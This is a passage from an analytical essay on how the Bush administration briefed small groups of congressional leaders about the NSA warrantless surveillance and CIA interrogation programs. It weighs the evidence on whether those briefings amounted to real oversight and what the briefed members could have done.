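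Rockefeller told Cheney that he was keeping a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the Senate committee's secure offices, so that he would have a record. He evidently expected that he might one day need to prove what he had said, which makes the letter slightly less trustworthy as evidence than a private diary would be. But he wrote it more than two years before the program became public, so he could not have adjusted it to fit the later argument.

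No reply from Cheney to Rockefeller's letter has surfaced. The journalist James Risen wrote in *State of War* that there was no evidence Rockefeller ever received one, a passage the digital rights group EFF quotes in its timeline of the program. A classified reply could have stayed secret, but the White House would have had an obvious reason to mention it once Rockefeller released the letter. Bush kept renewing the program, probably about five times between the July briefing and the following March.

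### The Justice Department's doubts

The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was not much better advised than Rockefeller. He certified the first presidential order on the day he learned about the program. Until May 2003, Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access, and his supervisor did not know he was working on it. Ashcroft asked the White House to clear his deputy and his chief of staff, but it did not approve the request.

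Patrick Philbin replaced Yoo as adviser on the program in 2003. By August, within weeks of Rockefeller's letter, he had begun to raise problems with Yoo's reasoning. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October, agreed with him. They eventually concluded that Yoo had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions could not show that those activities were legal. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the program under a "misimpression" about what the NSA was doing.

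The Justice Department's inspector general found that the flaws became apparent once more lawyers had access and tried to understand how the program worked. This is the closest the case comes to testing whether expert help would have mattered to Rockefeller. It probably would have, but a good lawyer alone might not have been enough, because Philbin and Goldsmith could also read Yoo's opinions and question the people running the program. According to emptywheel, Harman still had not seen the documents explaining the legal rationale in February 2008, by which time she had left the committee.

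James Comey, the deputy attorney general, gained access to the surveillance program in early 2004 and shared the lawyers' concerns. He was particularly troubled that Yoo's analysis meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully notifying Congress. On March 4 Ashcroft went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, which left Comey in charge. On March 9, two days before the current order was due to expire, Comey told White House officials that he could not support renewing certain activities without changes.

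### The meeting of March 10, 2004

Gonzales told investigators that Bush instructed Cheney on the morning of March 10 to call in the congressional leaders and tell them about the impasse. All eight came to the White House Situation Room late that afternoon. Cheney, Gonzales, Hayden, Tenet and other officials were there. The White House had not invited anyone from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard only one side of the legal dispute.

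Gonzales wrote in his notes that individual leaders raised thoughts and concerns. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007 that there had been a "consensus in the room" to continue the activities, "at least for now". Pelosi, Rockefeller and former Senate minority leader Tom Daschle then issued statements denying any consensus. Pelosi's office said she had made clear that she disagreed with what the White House was asking.

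These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a majority could have supported the program without there being a consensus. The New York Times reported, in a passage that emptywheel quotes, that Pelosi did not dispute that most of those present supported continuing the program, but said she had dissented and backed Comey's objections. If "those present" meant only the legislators, at least five of the eight were in favor, including at least one Democrat, since the group had four members from each party. If the phrase included the executive officials in the room, it doesn't show how the eight divided.

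Pelosi's account is harder to reconcile with Hayden's. Hayden told the inspectors general that no member of Congress had ever suggested in any of the briefings that the NSA should stop the program. Pelosi might have objected to continuing without the Justice Department's approval, rather than to the program itself, and Hayden might not have regarded that as a call to stop. The Justice Department's inspector general did not try to interview the congressional leaders about the meeting because this was outside the scope of the review. The available evidence is therefore one official's notes and the recollections, most of them offered three years later, of people with reputations to protect.

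There was also a dispute about which program the leaders had discussed. In his 2007 testimony, Gonzales said the dissent had concerned "other intelligence activities" and not the Terrorist Surveillance Program, the administration's name for the interceptions it had acknowledged. Shakir (2007), in ThinkProgress, pointed out that the declassified list included the March 10 meeting among the briefings on the Terrorist Surveillance Program. The inspectors general's findings partly support Gonzales, since the Justice Department's objections did concern other activities. But Bush had authorized both the interceptions and the other activities in a single order, so when an official said congressional leaders had supported the program, it was unclear which parts they had supported.

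On the evening of the briefing, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him to sign the renewal. Ashcroft refused. Gonzales told investigators that he might have mentioned during the visit that White House officials had met with congressional leaders "to pursue a legislative fix". If he did, the White House was using the briefing to seek Ashcroft's approval within hours of holding it.

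Bush renewed the program the next morning without the Justice Department's certification. Comey drafted a resignation letter, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told Bush he was considering resigning too. Mueller complained to Card that the hospital visit and the exclusion of the Justice Department from the congressional briefing looked like an attempt to get around Comey. On March 17 Bush ordered changes to some of the activities and ended others that the department considered legally unsupported.

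It seems clear that the threatened resignations influenced this decision more than anything the eight leaders had said. Bush had gone ahead after hearing from the leaders, but he changed course when he was about to lose much of the leadership of the Justice Department and the FBI. The eight did not meet as a group on the program again before the press revealed it, so no one briefed them together on how the dispute had ended.

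### December 2005

The New York Times revealed in December 2005 that the NSA was intercepting international communications without court orders. Bush confirmed this in a radio address on December 17 and said that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. In January he said that the members had been able to express approval or disapproval. Media Matters (2006), a liberal press watchdog, collected other such statements, including a speech on January 23 in which Bush asked, "if I wanted to break the law, why was I briefing Congress?"

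Bush's question had some force, because a president who wanted to hide a crime would be taking a risk by describing it to members of the other party. But the argument works only if those members could recognize that the program was illegal and act on it. Rockefeller had told Cheney in writing in 2003 that he could not tell whether it was legal.

Rockefeller released the letter on December 19. In the accompanying statement, which Progress Pond reposted, he said the administration had never given the briefed members "an opportunity to either approve or disapprove the NSA program". UPI (2005) described the letter as written proof that he had serious concerns in July 2003. Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, told The Washington Times (2005) that he remembered support from Rockefeller and no objections.

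Harman's position was more awkward because she had supported the program. On December 21 she said she had received briefings since 2003 on a "foreign collection program that targeted Al Qaeda". Media Matters nevertheless included her among the Democratic leaders who disputed that the administration had briefed them on the program's details.

On December 17, six members of the House committee asked that all its members be briefed. Hayden was prepared to do so the next day, but Card turned the request down, according to a February statement by Harman (2006). The program's existence was already public knowledge, and Hayden, the NSA's former director, was willing to discuss it with legislators who held the highest clearances. Some operational details may still have needed protection, but it is hard to believe that secrecy alone required the White House to keep the audience so small.

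### Was it legal to tell so few?

Harman's letter to Bush of January 4, 2006 is mostly a legal argument, though it is best known for its complaint that members could not take notes or consult their lawyers. Harman (2006) argued that the program was intelligence collection, not covert action, so the eight-member exception did not apply. She called the failure to brief the full committees "a continuing violation of the National Security Act".

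Harman wrote that she had reviewed the law and "now" believed this, almost three years after her first briefing. The definition of covert action was never secret, but she seems to have looked it up only after the program became public. Hoekstra, the committee's Republican chair, responded by citing her past support for the program, according to CBS News' *Key Dem*.

Two weeks later a specialist at the Congressional Research Service reached a similar but more tentative conclusion. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* (Cumming 2006) argued that the program, as the press had described it, looked more like intelligence collection than covert action. If so, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". The NSA's inspector general later described all four authorized activities as collection, which removed much of the uncertainty about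 the facts.

Calling the program covert action would not have justified briefing so few members of Congress. The covert action exception allowed Bush to limit notice to eight leaders, but he usually told only four. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, later made this objection, as emptywheel noted.

The administration's best remaining defense was the "due regard" clause on protecting sources and methods, which Cumming took seriously. In 1980 the Senate committee had accepted that the executive might, in extremely rare circumstances, withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection program. But Cumming observed that Congress had not explicitly recognized a right to withhold the program's existence. The administration could answer that merely discussing the program would expose how the NSA worked. It could also point out that committee leaders had accepted limited briefings for years.

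Cumming also noted a gap in the committees' procedures. Both committees' rules entitled every member to see all papers and other material that their committee received. An oral briefing at the White House delivers no papers to the committee, so the other members had nothing to request under these rules.

The administration finally briefed both full committees on May 17, 2006, a day before the Senate committee was to consider Hayden's nomination as CIA director. Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* quotes Harman as saying it was a shame "it took an endangered nomination to make this happen". Rockefeller (2006), in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement*, welcomed the decision but said it had taken "way too long". Roberts, who had defended the earlier briefings, now said there was "no way we could fulfill our collective constitutional responsibilities" without this knowledge, which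 most of his committee had lacked for more than four years. Congress did not amend the rules on limited notification until 2010.

### How the case fits the five conditions

The White House's control over who was briefed is well documented. Gonzales testified that Bush personally decided who outside the operation could know about it. The group also tended to grow when the White House needed something. It briefed Inouye and Stevens when it presumably needed money, the party leaders when the Justice Department refused to certify the program, and the full committees when Hayden needed confirmation. These motives are partly inferred from the timing.

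The evidence that members could not get help is stronger for Rockefeller than for the others because he complained about it at the time. Harman did not make the same complaint until 2006, and no written rule against consulting staff has become public. The inspectors general counted briefings to members "and their staff" without specifying which staff attended or when. Hayden said he kept answering for as long as members had questions. He may well have done so, but a member without a lawyer might not have known to ask about FISA's 15-day wartime exception.

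Rockefeller and other members said the administration had prohibited them from discussing the program with colleagues. No statute seems to have required this silence, so the restriction probably depended on the members' willingness to obey it. Four leaders attended the July 2003 briefing together and could have compared impressions afterwards, but there is no good record of whether they did.

None of the members had a vote. The leaders may have had some leverage at the March 2004 meeting, because the White House seems to have wanted their agreement. A unanimous objection might have stopped the renewal. But Bush signed the order the next morning over the Justice Department's objection, so it seems more likely that he would have continued anyway, at least for a few days.

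The case best fits the last condition, that the executive later cites the briefing as consultation or consent. Bush himself repeatedly cited the briefings this way. Pelosi had asked for the list of briefings to be declassified, and it was then used against her. The Fox News commentary *Some of Congress Briefed on NSA Wiretapping, Other Programs Since 2001* treated her attendance as an answer to Democratic criticism and said the records made Bush "look good", although she had questioned his authority as early as October 2001 and said that she dissented in 2004.

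There is little evidence that officials planned this use of the briefings from the beginning. Gonzales did tell investigators that, for "purely political considerations", Attorney General Ashcroft's approval would be valuable if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program. He was talking about Ashcroft's signature, not the briefings, so his remark shows only that at least one senior official had thought about who else's name would be attached to the program if it came under scrutiny.

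The strongest rival to the co-optation account is that many of the members simply agreed with the program. In 2008 Congress passed a law that gave the government broader authority to intercept international communications than Bush's acknowledged program had used. Rockefeller supported legal immunity for the telephone companies that had helped the NSA, despite his letter. These later votes make it hard to argue that secrecy alone kept Congress from rejecting the interception of international calls, though they do not prove that members would have approved the original program in 2001, when it bypassed the courts and the existing statute. The co-optation account is more convincing for the activities that Bush changed or ended in March 2004, because lawyers in his own administration concluded, once they could examine those activities properly, that they had no legal basis.

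## Did the CIA interrogation briefings follow the same pattern?

The CIA questioned suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad during much of the time that the National Security Agency ran its warrantless surveillance program. The agency briefed mostly the same committee leaders about the interrogations, but aides attended many of the early sessions. If Rockefeller's main problem with the surveillance program was that he had nobody to advise him, the interrogation briefings should have worked better.

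The program grew out of a covert action order that Bush signed on September 17, 2001, authorizing the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious terrorist threat. The order did not mention interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In the following months, CIA lawyers discussed the new detention powers with committee staff, who worried about the lack of legal review. One of the lawyers said these talks were "the only peer review" they had engaged in and helped them understand what the order legally allowed. So staff had some influence before the CIA held its first prisoner.

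That prisoner was Abu Zubaydah, captured in March 2002. The CIA told the committee about his detention but did not mention coercive methods. On August 1 the Justice Department approved ten methods for use on him. The CIA called them enhanced interrogation techniques, and they included waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times.

### Four years of restricted briefings

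The committees' leaders first heard about the techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. The CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), a chronology the agency compiled years later, is the fullest list of who attended the briefings.

| Date | Legislators | Aides | Subject, according to the CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2002 | Porter Goss, Nancy Pelosi | Tim Sample, Michael Sheehy | Techniques used on Abu Zubaydah |
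| September 27, 2002 | Bob Graham, Richard Shelby | Alfred Cumming, Bill Duhnke | Techniques used on Abu Zubaydah |
| February 4, 2003 | Pat Roberts | Chris Mellon, Bill Duhnke | Techniques, including "how the water board was used"; existence of tapes |
| February 5, 2003 | Porter Goss, Jane Harman | Patrick Murray, Louise Healey, Michael Sheehy | Techniques; plan to destroy tapes |
| September 4, 2003 | Roberts and Rockefeller; Goss and Harman | Two at each session | Slides naming and describing the techniques |

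The chronology lists 18 briefings before September 6, 2006, but the eight leaders never heard about the program together. Harry Reid, the Senate minority leader, first appears on that date, and the Speaker never appears.

In late 2005 the administration briefed several Republicans outside the intelligence committees. The Senate had just passed its version of the Detainee Treatment Act, which included Senator John McCain's ban on cruel treatment of prisoners. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Vice President's office directed the CIA to brief selected Republican senators, including McCain, to influence negotiations over the final bill. Most members of that committee had still received no briefing on the program. *Cheney Ran the CIA's Torture Briefings* (Harper's, 2009) cites a Washington Post report that Cheney personally oversaw at least four briefings of senior members of Congress.

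Goss, by then the CIA's director, briefed the full Senate committee on detention in March 2006 but left out the interrogation techniques. His successor, Michael Hayden, finally described them to both full committees on September 6, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By that day, 117 of the 119 known CIA detainees had entered custody.

### Graham's requests and Harman's letter

Graham asked the CIA for more information after his briefing. The agency put him off, knowing he would leave the committee in January 2003, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). In November he proposed that the committee assess the interrogations itself. The CIA discouraged the idea at the February 4 briefing, and Roberts, the new chairman, dropped it, according to a CIA memo quoted in emptywheel's *Senator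 Bob Graham* (2010).

Harman had been the House committee's senior Democrat for only a few weeks when she heard about the techniques. Five days later she wrote to Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, and she at least got a reply. In her letter, later published by the Office of Congresswoman Jane Harman (2008), she noted his assurance that government lawyers had found the techniques lawful, but said they raised "profound policy questions". She asked what policy review had taken place and whether Bush had approved the techniques, but did not ask the CIA to stop using them.

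Muller had told Harman that the CIA planned to destroy videotape of Abu Zubaydah once its inspector general finished an inquiry. She urged the agency to reconsider, because the tape would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate".

Emptywheel's *CIA Met with White House About How to Respond* (2009) reports that CIA officials met with the White House to discuss their reply. Muller wrote back on February 28 that he should not comment on policy, though it would be "fair to assume" that the executive branch had addressed it. He didn't mention the tapes or answer her question about Bush.

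The Senate study found no CIA record that an agency officer had briefed Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, but Bush wrote in his memoir that he had heard about them in 2002. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not get a briefing on the details until September 2003. A CIA email from July 2003 reported White House concern that he would "blow his stack".

Two days after the first House briefing, CIA lawyers had begun discussing a proposal on disposing of the tapes, according to the ACLU's *Selected Chronology of the CIA's Destruction of 92 Videotapes* (2009). Goss and Justice Department lawyers also advised against destroying them, according to JURIST (2007). The CIA destroyed them anyway in November 2005, the day after the Senate rejected Senator Carl Levin's proposal for an independent commission on detainees, which CIA lawyers had feared would bring the tapes to light.

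When Hayden disclosed in December 2007 that the tapes had been destroyed, he said some members of Congress had known about them. Harman responded the next day with a statement, Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Rep. Harman Calls On Her Letter To CIA To Be Declassified* (2007). Hayden could say publicly that the CIA had informed members, but Harman could not publish her objection until the CIA declassified it.

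### The 2009 dispute over who knew

Pelosi, by then Speaker, said in April 2009 that the CIA had not told her in September 2002 that interrogators had waterboarded a prisoner. She later accused the agency of "misinforming" her. Legislators asked the CIA for its records, and it sent them the chronology on May 6.

The chronology does not settle her claim. Its entries for both September 2002 briefings list a description of the techniques "that had been employed". Waterboarding was one of those techniques, so a complete briefing would have covered it. But the entries do not name waterboarding, although the entry for Roberts's briefing five months later does. Graham, whom the CIA briefed about three weeks after Pelosi, also said that nobody had mentioned waterboarding.

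Graham could check the CIA's records against his own because he had logged his daily activities in spiral notebooks for decades. He asked the CIA when it had briefed him, and it gave two dates in April 2002 and two in September. His notebooks showed that three of these briefings had not happened, and the CIA eventually agreed, as he said in a statement that Leopold (2009) quotes. The April dates should have looked suspicious anyway, since the Justice Department did not approve the techniques until August. The published chronology lists only one briefing for Graham, on September 27.

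Graham's notebooks could show that a briefing had not happened, but not what was said at one that had. According to Crooks and Liars (2009), Graham said he could not take proper notes of briefings and could only log their topics and number. His memory was also fallible. According to emptywheel's *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (2009), he first said he did not recall aides attending such briefings. He later said that staff had been present.

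NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list* describes further problems with the CIA's chronology. It placed Mellon, a Senate aide, at a July 2004 briefing, although he had left the Senate that April. It also listed Goss as a member of Congress at a March 2005 briefing, when he was running the CIA. The agency conceded the first error but said the second entry matched its records. Because nobody had kept transcripts, the agency had assembled the list from notes, memos and recollections. Leon Panetta, by then CIA director, told the House committee that it would have to decide for itself whether the list was accurate.

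These mistakes look more careless than deliberate, but they show how little a member could do to correct the CIA's account. Most legislators do not keep notebooks like Graham's, and even he had no independent record of what the briefers had told him. He suggested letting members review the CIA's record of a briefing and either sign it or dissent, according to Crooks and Liars.

### The Senate study and its critics

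The Senate committee voted 14–1 in March 2009 to investigate the program. Republicans soon withdrew because a reopened criminal inquiry made it likely that many witnesses would refuse interviews. The staff relied instead on more than six million pages of CIA material. The committee approved the study 9–6 in 2012 and published a summary in December 2014.

The study concluded that the CIA gave inaccurate information to the committee's leaders before September 2006 and to the full committee afterwards. The errors concerned how interrogators used the techniques and what they learned by using them. For example, in March 2006 the CIA told committee aides that it kept questioning separate from coercion, but its own records showed that interrogators combined them.

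In its 2013 response, the CIA acknowledged that some of its statements had been wrong but denied that it had intentionally misled Congress. It argued that deception on this scale would have required a years-long conspiracy involving three former directors. This is a reasonable objection to the study's claim that the CIA "actively avoided or impeded" oversight, but members could have received bad information without any conspiracy. According to Senator Mark Udall, CIA general counsel Stephen Preston conceded that year that the agency's briefings had included "inaccurate information".

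The committee's Republicans made a stronger point in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), noting that some restricted briefings had no transcripts and that the study had not interviewed the people who attended. They concluded that nobody could document how much the leaders had heard. This is a serious problem for claims about 2002 and 2003, but less so for claims about the full Senate committee's session in September 2006, which has a transcript.

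The two sides also disagreed about whether the CIA had refused to share documents. Rockefeller had asked for the full committee to see more than 100 documents from an inspector general's review. In January 2006 the office of the director of national intelligence turned him down because the White House had restricted such material to the committee's leaders and staff directors. The study called this a refusal, while the Republicans replied that Rockefeller himself could have read the documents. Both descriptions seem accurate, but even if Rockefeller had read the documents, he could not have discussed them with most of his committee.

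### Was the program covert action?

As with surveillance, whether the administration could lawfully tell so few legislators depended partly on whether the program was covert action or intelligence collection, and officials disagreed about which it was. Secrecy News (2009) reported that Dennis Blair, as nominee for director of national intelligence, had said the CIA program was not covert action and should not have been briefed only to the Gang of Eight. Hayden said in April 2009 that it "began life as a covert action". Panetta, asked about both programs before his confirmation, said the surveillance was not covert action but did not address the interrogations. Neither he nor Blair had yet seen the classified details.

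Hayden seems to have been right about the program's origin. Bush's 2001 order was a covert action document, and both the Senate study and its Republican critics treated the program as covert action. Blair's answer had some basis, since the CIA questioned prisoners mainly to gather intelligence, but secretly holding them in foreign countries looks more like covert action.

Even if the program was covert action, the briefings fit the law poorly. Chambliss and colleagues defended the CIA by quoting the statute's limited notification clause, but the CIA initially told only four of the eight leaders, as with surveillance. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law also required notice of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding, normally before it began. Waterboarding a prisoner in a secret prison was surely such an undertaking, and the leaders heard about it only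 afterward, though the administration could argue that the 2001 order already covered interrogation and no new notice was necessary. The Republicans replied that telling the leaders within a month or so did not amount to avoiding oversight, which is a fair point about motive but doesn't answer the legal objection.

### What difference did the aides make?

The aides probably helped somewhat by providing continuity when the committees' leaders changed. Sheehy attended the House briefings in both September 2002 and February 2003, and Duhnke attended the corresponding Senate briefings, so each could compare what the CIA disclosed each time. Harman also asked sharper questions in her letter than she is known to have asked about surveillance at the time, though there is no direct evidence that an aide helped her write it.

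But aides needed documents as well as a presentation to judge the program properly, and Harman never received the Justice Department opinions she requested. Rockefeller recalled that the CIA rejected his follow-up requests and sometimes barred him from consulting his counsel or other staff. In *Additional Views*, he called the briefings a "box checking exercise" intended to "provide cover". He wrote this more than a decade after his first briefing, so it is weaker evidence than his 2003 letter to Cheney.

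The other conditions resembled those of the surveillance program, but the interrogation case was worse because the administration chose whom to brief in order to influence a specific bill and later cited the briefings in a legal argument. In July 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered whether the techniques were so extreme as to "shock the conscience", a constitutional test of government conduct. It argued that Congress had endorsed the program by passing the Military Commissions Act in 2006. In support, it wrote that none of the members Hayden had privately briefed before the act passed had said the program should stop or that the techniques were inappropriate.

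The study found that this was untrue. McCain had told the CIA on September 11, 2006, that he considered the techniques, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, torture. Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to Hayden later that month that she was "unable to understand why the CIA needs to maintain this program". Even after senators had written to him with their concerns, Hayden told a group of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program".

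Some leaders may have stayed quiet because they agreed with the program, as Roberts's quick retreat from Graham's proposed assessment suggests. But objections increased after more members and staff were briefed, as the co-optation account would predict. Feinstein wrote three weeks after the first full committee briefing. In May 2007, shortly after the CIA allowed more staff to attend, Senator Russ Feingold wrote that he could not support the program, and Feinstein, Chuck Hagel and Ron Wyden expressed "deep discomfort" with the techniques.

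The comparison is imperfect because some of these senators might have objected anyway. Bush had made the program public by then, and Democrats had won control of Congress in November 2006. The wider audience could also legislate rather than only write letters. Within about a year of the first full briefings, House and Senate negotiators on the annual intelligence bill voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008, and Bush vetoed it in March.

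## Could the briefed members have done more?

Many Republicans thought that members of Congress who had sat quietly through the briefings had only themselves to blame. Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, made this argument on December 20, 2005, the day after Rockefeller released his 2003 letter to Cheney. Roberts said that senators have tools for exercising power over the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, in The American Spectator, printed his full statement, which said Rockefeller could have talked to him or to other briefed members, raised objections with Cheney in person, or pursued "any number of legislative remedies". Roberts said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. He remembered Rockefeller telling Cheney many times that he supported the program, most recently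 two weeks earlier.

Rockefeller replied that he had raised his concerns with Cheney and other briefed members "from the first day", and that the White House had never addressed those concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Without transcripts, it is hard to say who was right. Roberts may not have known about the letter, since Rockefeller had sent it to Cheney and kept a copy in a sealed envelope. Rockefeller may also have praised the interception of al-Qaeda's calls while doubting other parts of the program.

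That same day, reporters asked Scott McClellan, the White House spokesman, how lawmakers could have acted on what they heard. "You should ask members of Congress that question," he said. Roberts was not much more specific and named no legislative remedy. His argument depends on whether members had tools they could use without breaking secrecy.

### Complaining to the president

A private complaint to the president or a senior adviser breaks no secrecy rule. Pete Hoekstra said he had once got Bush to change a policy this way. In a news story excerpted in Hot Air's *Hoekstra to Pelosi* (2009), he said that within the past three years he had taken three or four concerns to his party's House leaders and had met Bush a couple of times. He called Pelosi's claim that she could do nothing about waterboarding the "lamest of lame excuses".

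Hoekstra does not seem to have named the policy that Bush changed, so nobody can check the claim. His examples also date from about 2006 on, after the press had exposed the surveillance program and the secret prisons. By then the White House had more reason to keep its remaining allies in Congress happy.

At least one of Hoekstra's complaints became public. In a May 2006 letter to Bush, he wrote as chairman of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) that he had learned of alleged intelligence activities that nobody had described to his committee. He called this a possible "violation of law" and "a direct affront to me". The Los Angeles Times' *Republican Complains of Secrecy* reports that a whistleblower told him about the programs and that the administration briefed him only afterwards. The New York Sun's *Hoekstra Says White House ‘Outside the Law’* adds that he had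 asked about them by code name, and that members of both intelligence committees were then briefed.

Hoekstra's complaint got results, but he was a Republican chairman and somebody inside the agencies had told him what to ask about. Rockefeller had neither advantage in 2003. In his letter, Hoekstra also objected to Bush's choice of Stephen Kappes as deputy director of the CIA, but Kappes got the job.

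Silvestre Reyes, the Democrat who succeeded Hoekstra as chairman, was more pessimistic. He told The Hill in 2009 that the system was "a one-way discussion" in which the agencies would do what they were going to do. In a letter to CIA employees that week, he said he wanted to move "from mere notification to real discussion" (quoted in emptywheel's *EXCLUSIVE!! Pro-Torture Spooks Continue to Play Journalists for Chumps!!*, 2009).

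### The plan for Iraq's election

There is better evidence that a private objection helped stop a covert plan for Iraq's January 2005 election. The CIA believed that Iran was spending heavily to help religious Shiite parties, and proposed secret support for moderate candidates. In September 2004 Time magazine reported that Pelosi, by then the House minority leader, "came unglued" when she heard of the plan. She had strong words by phone with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser. PTI's *CIA's Iraq plan shot down* (2004) relayed this report, along with a senior official's hint that the administration had scaled back the plan under pressure from Congress. Lawmakers from both parties had also raised questions, according to Time's *How Much U.S. Help?*

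Accounts of what happened next differ. Time reported that officials had written the finding several months earlier. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, wrote in August 2007 that Bush signed it in the fall of 2004 and that the CIA learned less than a week later that it had been called off. According to his column, which Collective Madness' *Political Stupidity, Historical Ignorance and Naive Ideology* (2007) reposted, CIA officers in Baghdad then had to ask Iraqi politicians to return any money they had received. Other sources were unsure whether Bush had signed the finding before Congress objected.

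It is also uncertain whether all the aid stopped. The Irish Times' *Bush backed covert election aid for Iraqi parties* describes a 2005 article in which the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh alleged that the White House went ahead with some of the funding through retired CIA officers. In a statement, a White House spokesman denied that the United States had covertly helped individual candidates but did not address aid to parties. If Hersh was right, the objection may have moved part of the operation out of Congress's sight instead of ending it.

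Shimer's *A Modern-Day History of American Covert Action* is the most useful account because several officials spoke on the record. Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader at the time, said that he had opposed the plan and that Pelosi was "very vocal" against it. But John Negroponte, then ambassador to Iraq, recalled that the CIA's representatives were the least keen to be involved, and John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director, did not disagree. Ignatius reported that Rice had also sided with Pelosi. So Pelosi and Daschle probably helped to defeat the plan, but Bush might have dropped it without them.

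Pelosi and Daschle were party leaders, not intelligence committee leaders, so this was probably a Gang of Eight briefing. They had no vote and presumably could not consult their colleagues, but they could judge without legal advice whether it was wise to secretly help candidates in an election that the United States had promised would be free. Congressional leaders had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar operation in 2000, when President Bill Clinton had the CIA help opponents of Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Trent Lott, the Republican Senate majority leader, told Shimer that he had wholeheartedly supported that operation.

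Marc Thiessen, a former Bush speechwriter, used the Iraq case against Pelosi in *Why did Pelosi not stop waterboarding?* (2010). She had said in May 2009 that no letter would have stopped the CIA's interrogations, and that Harman, her successor as the House committee's senior Democrat, was the appropriate person to protest. Thiessen pointed out that Pelosi no longer held that post in 2004 but called Rice anyway. He concluded that "by her silence, Pelosi gave her consent".

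Consent is too strong a word, since a silent member may not know what to do. But Thiessen was right that Pelosi could have called Rice about waterboarding too. Pelosi's other explanation, which The Washington Times (2009) reported, is unconvincing. She said that interrogators had already used the technique by the time members heard about it, so objecting was "beyond the point". But Pelosi acknowledged learning in February 2003 that the CIA was using waterboarding, and the next month interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks. Pelosi would have lost little by calling, though a call might well have failed, because the CIA wanted to continue the interrogations, whereas it had doubts about the Iraq plan.

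### Telling other members

The briefed members could also have talked to each other, as Roberts suggested. This was probably the easiest option, and the administration had little reason under the secrecy rules to object. Talking to Roberts would not have achieved much, since he supported the program, but Pelosi had questioned it in writing as early as October 2001. If Rockefeller knew the administration had briefed her, he could have discussed the program with her and perhaps signed a joint letter. They are not known to have discussed it before March 2004, when both attended the White House meeting on the Justice Department's refusal to certify the program.

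Telling the full committee was riskier, because the White House could have accused Rockefeller of breaking its conditions and refused to brief him again. He would then have lost his only official source of information about a program he was trying to understand. But telling the committee was apparently legal, and the sponsors of the 1980 law had expected the eight leaders to decide when to do it. It would also have been different from leaking to the press, because Congress has its own security arrangements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes.

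Roberts, as chairman, would presumably not have wanted a meeting on the subject. A chairman could not easily prevent one today, because the committee's current rules, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), allow a group of members to call a meeting themselves if the chairman fails to act on their written request within seven days. The rules also require the staff director to keep a record of committee proceedings. Even if a meeting changed nobody's mind, it would have an advantage over a White House briefing, because members could later prove what they had said.

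A senator can also take a secret to the whole Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* explains that officials clear the chamber and galleries of everyone except members and essential staff. One senator's motion and another's second are enough to close the Senate's doors. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, used this procedure on November 1, 2005, to demand progress on an inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq. He had known about the surveillance program since February of that year. A secret session on surveillance would have told 100 senators about a program known to only a handful, and a single leak could have ruined it. But Democratic leaders were clearly willing to use the procedure when they felt sure of their case.

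### Money, bills and nominees

Members can try to cut off a program's money, but not by themselves. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from its contingency reserve, a fund that Congress fills each year without knowing exactly how the agency will spend it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the eight could urge the committees not to refill the reserve, which would pressure the executive. To do so, they would have to tell the committees about the operation. Even then, the CIA could begin with the money it already had.

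The reserve was also little help against the surveillance program, which the National Security Agency ran as intelligence collection. The intelligence committees did not fully control the agencies' money either. Pelosi complained in 2009 that the Bush administration had moved intelligence requests into supplemental spending bills, which went to the appropriations committees. There is no public record of briefed members trying to cut off money for either the surveillance or the interrogation program while it was still secret.

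Congress has sometimes cut off money for covert action. In 1984 it barred the intelligence agencies from spending on the Nicaraguan rebels. By then the operation was public knowledge, so ordinary members could debate it and vote. The Reagan administration responded by finding money elsewhere, including from arms sales to Iran.

A bill to restrict a secret program is even harder to write. A bill that describes the program reveals it. A vaguer bill may not restrict much, and the sponsor still has to explain to colleagues why they should vote for it.

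Blocking nominees is more practical, because a senator can delay a nomination without publicly explaining why. Thiessen listed this among the tools Pelosi could have used with help from the Senate. Rockefeller had a good opportunity in April 2005, when the Senate confirmed Hayden, who had built the surveillance program, as the first principal deputy director of national intelligence. Rockefeller could have told Cheney privately that he would oppose Hayden until the full committee heard about the program. He does not appear to have tried. Holding up a respected general in wartime without saying why would have been awkward, but the threat alone might have had some effect, as Hayden's nomination to run the CIA seems to have had in May 2006.

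### Making the secret public

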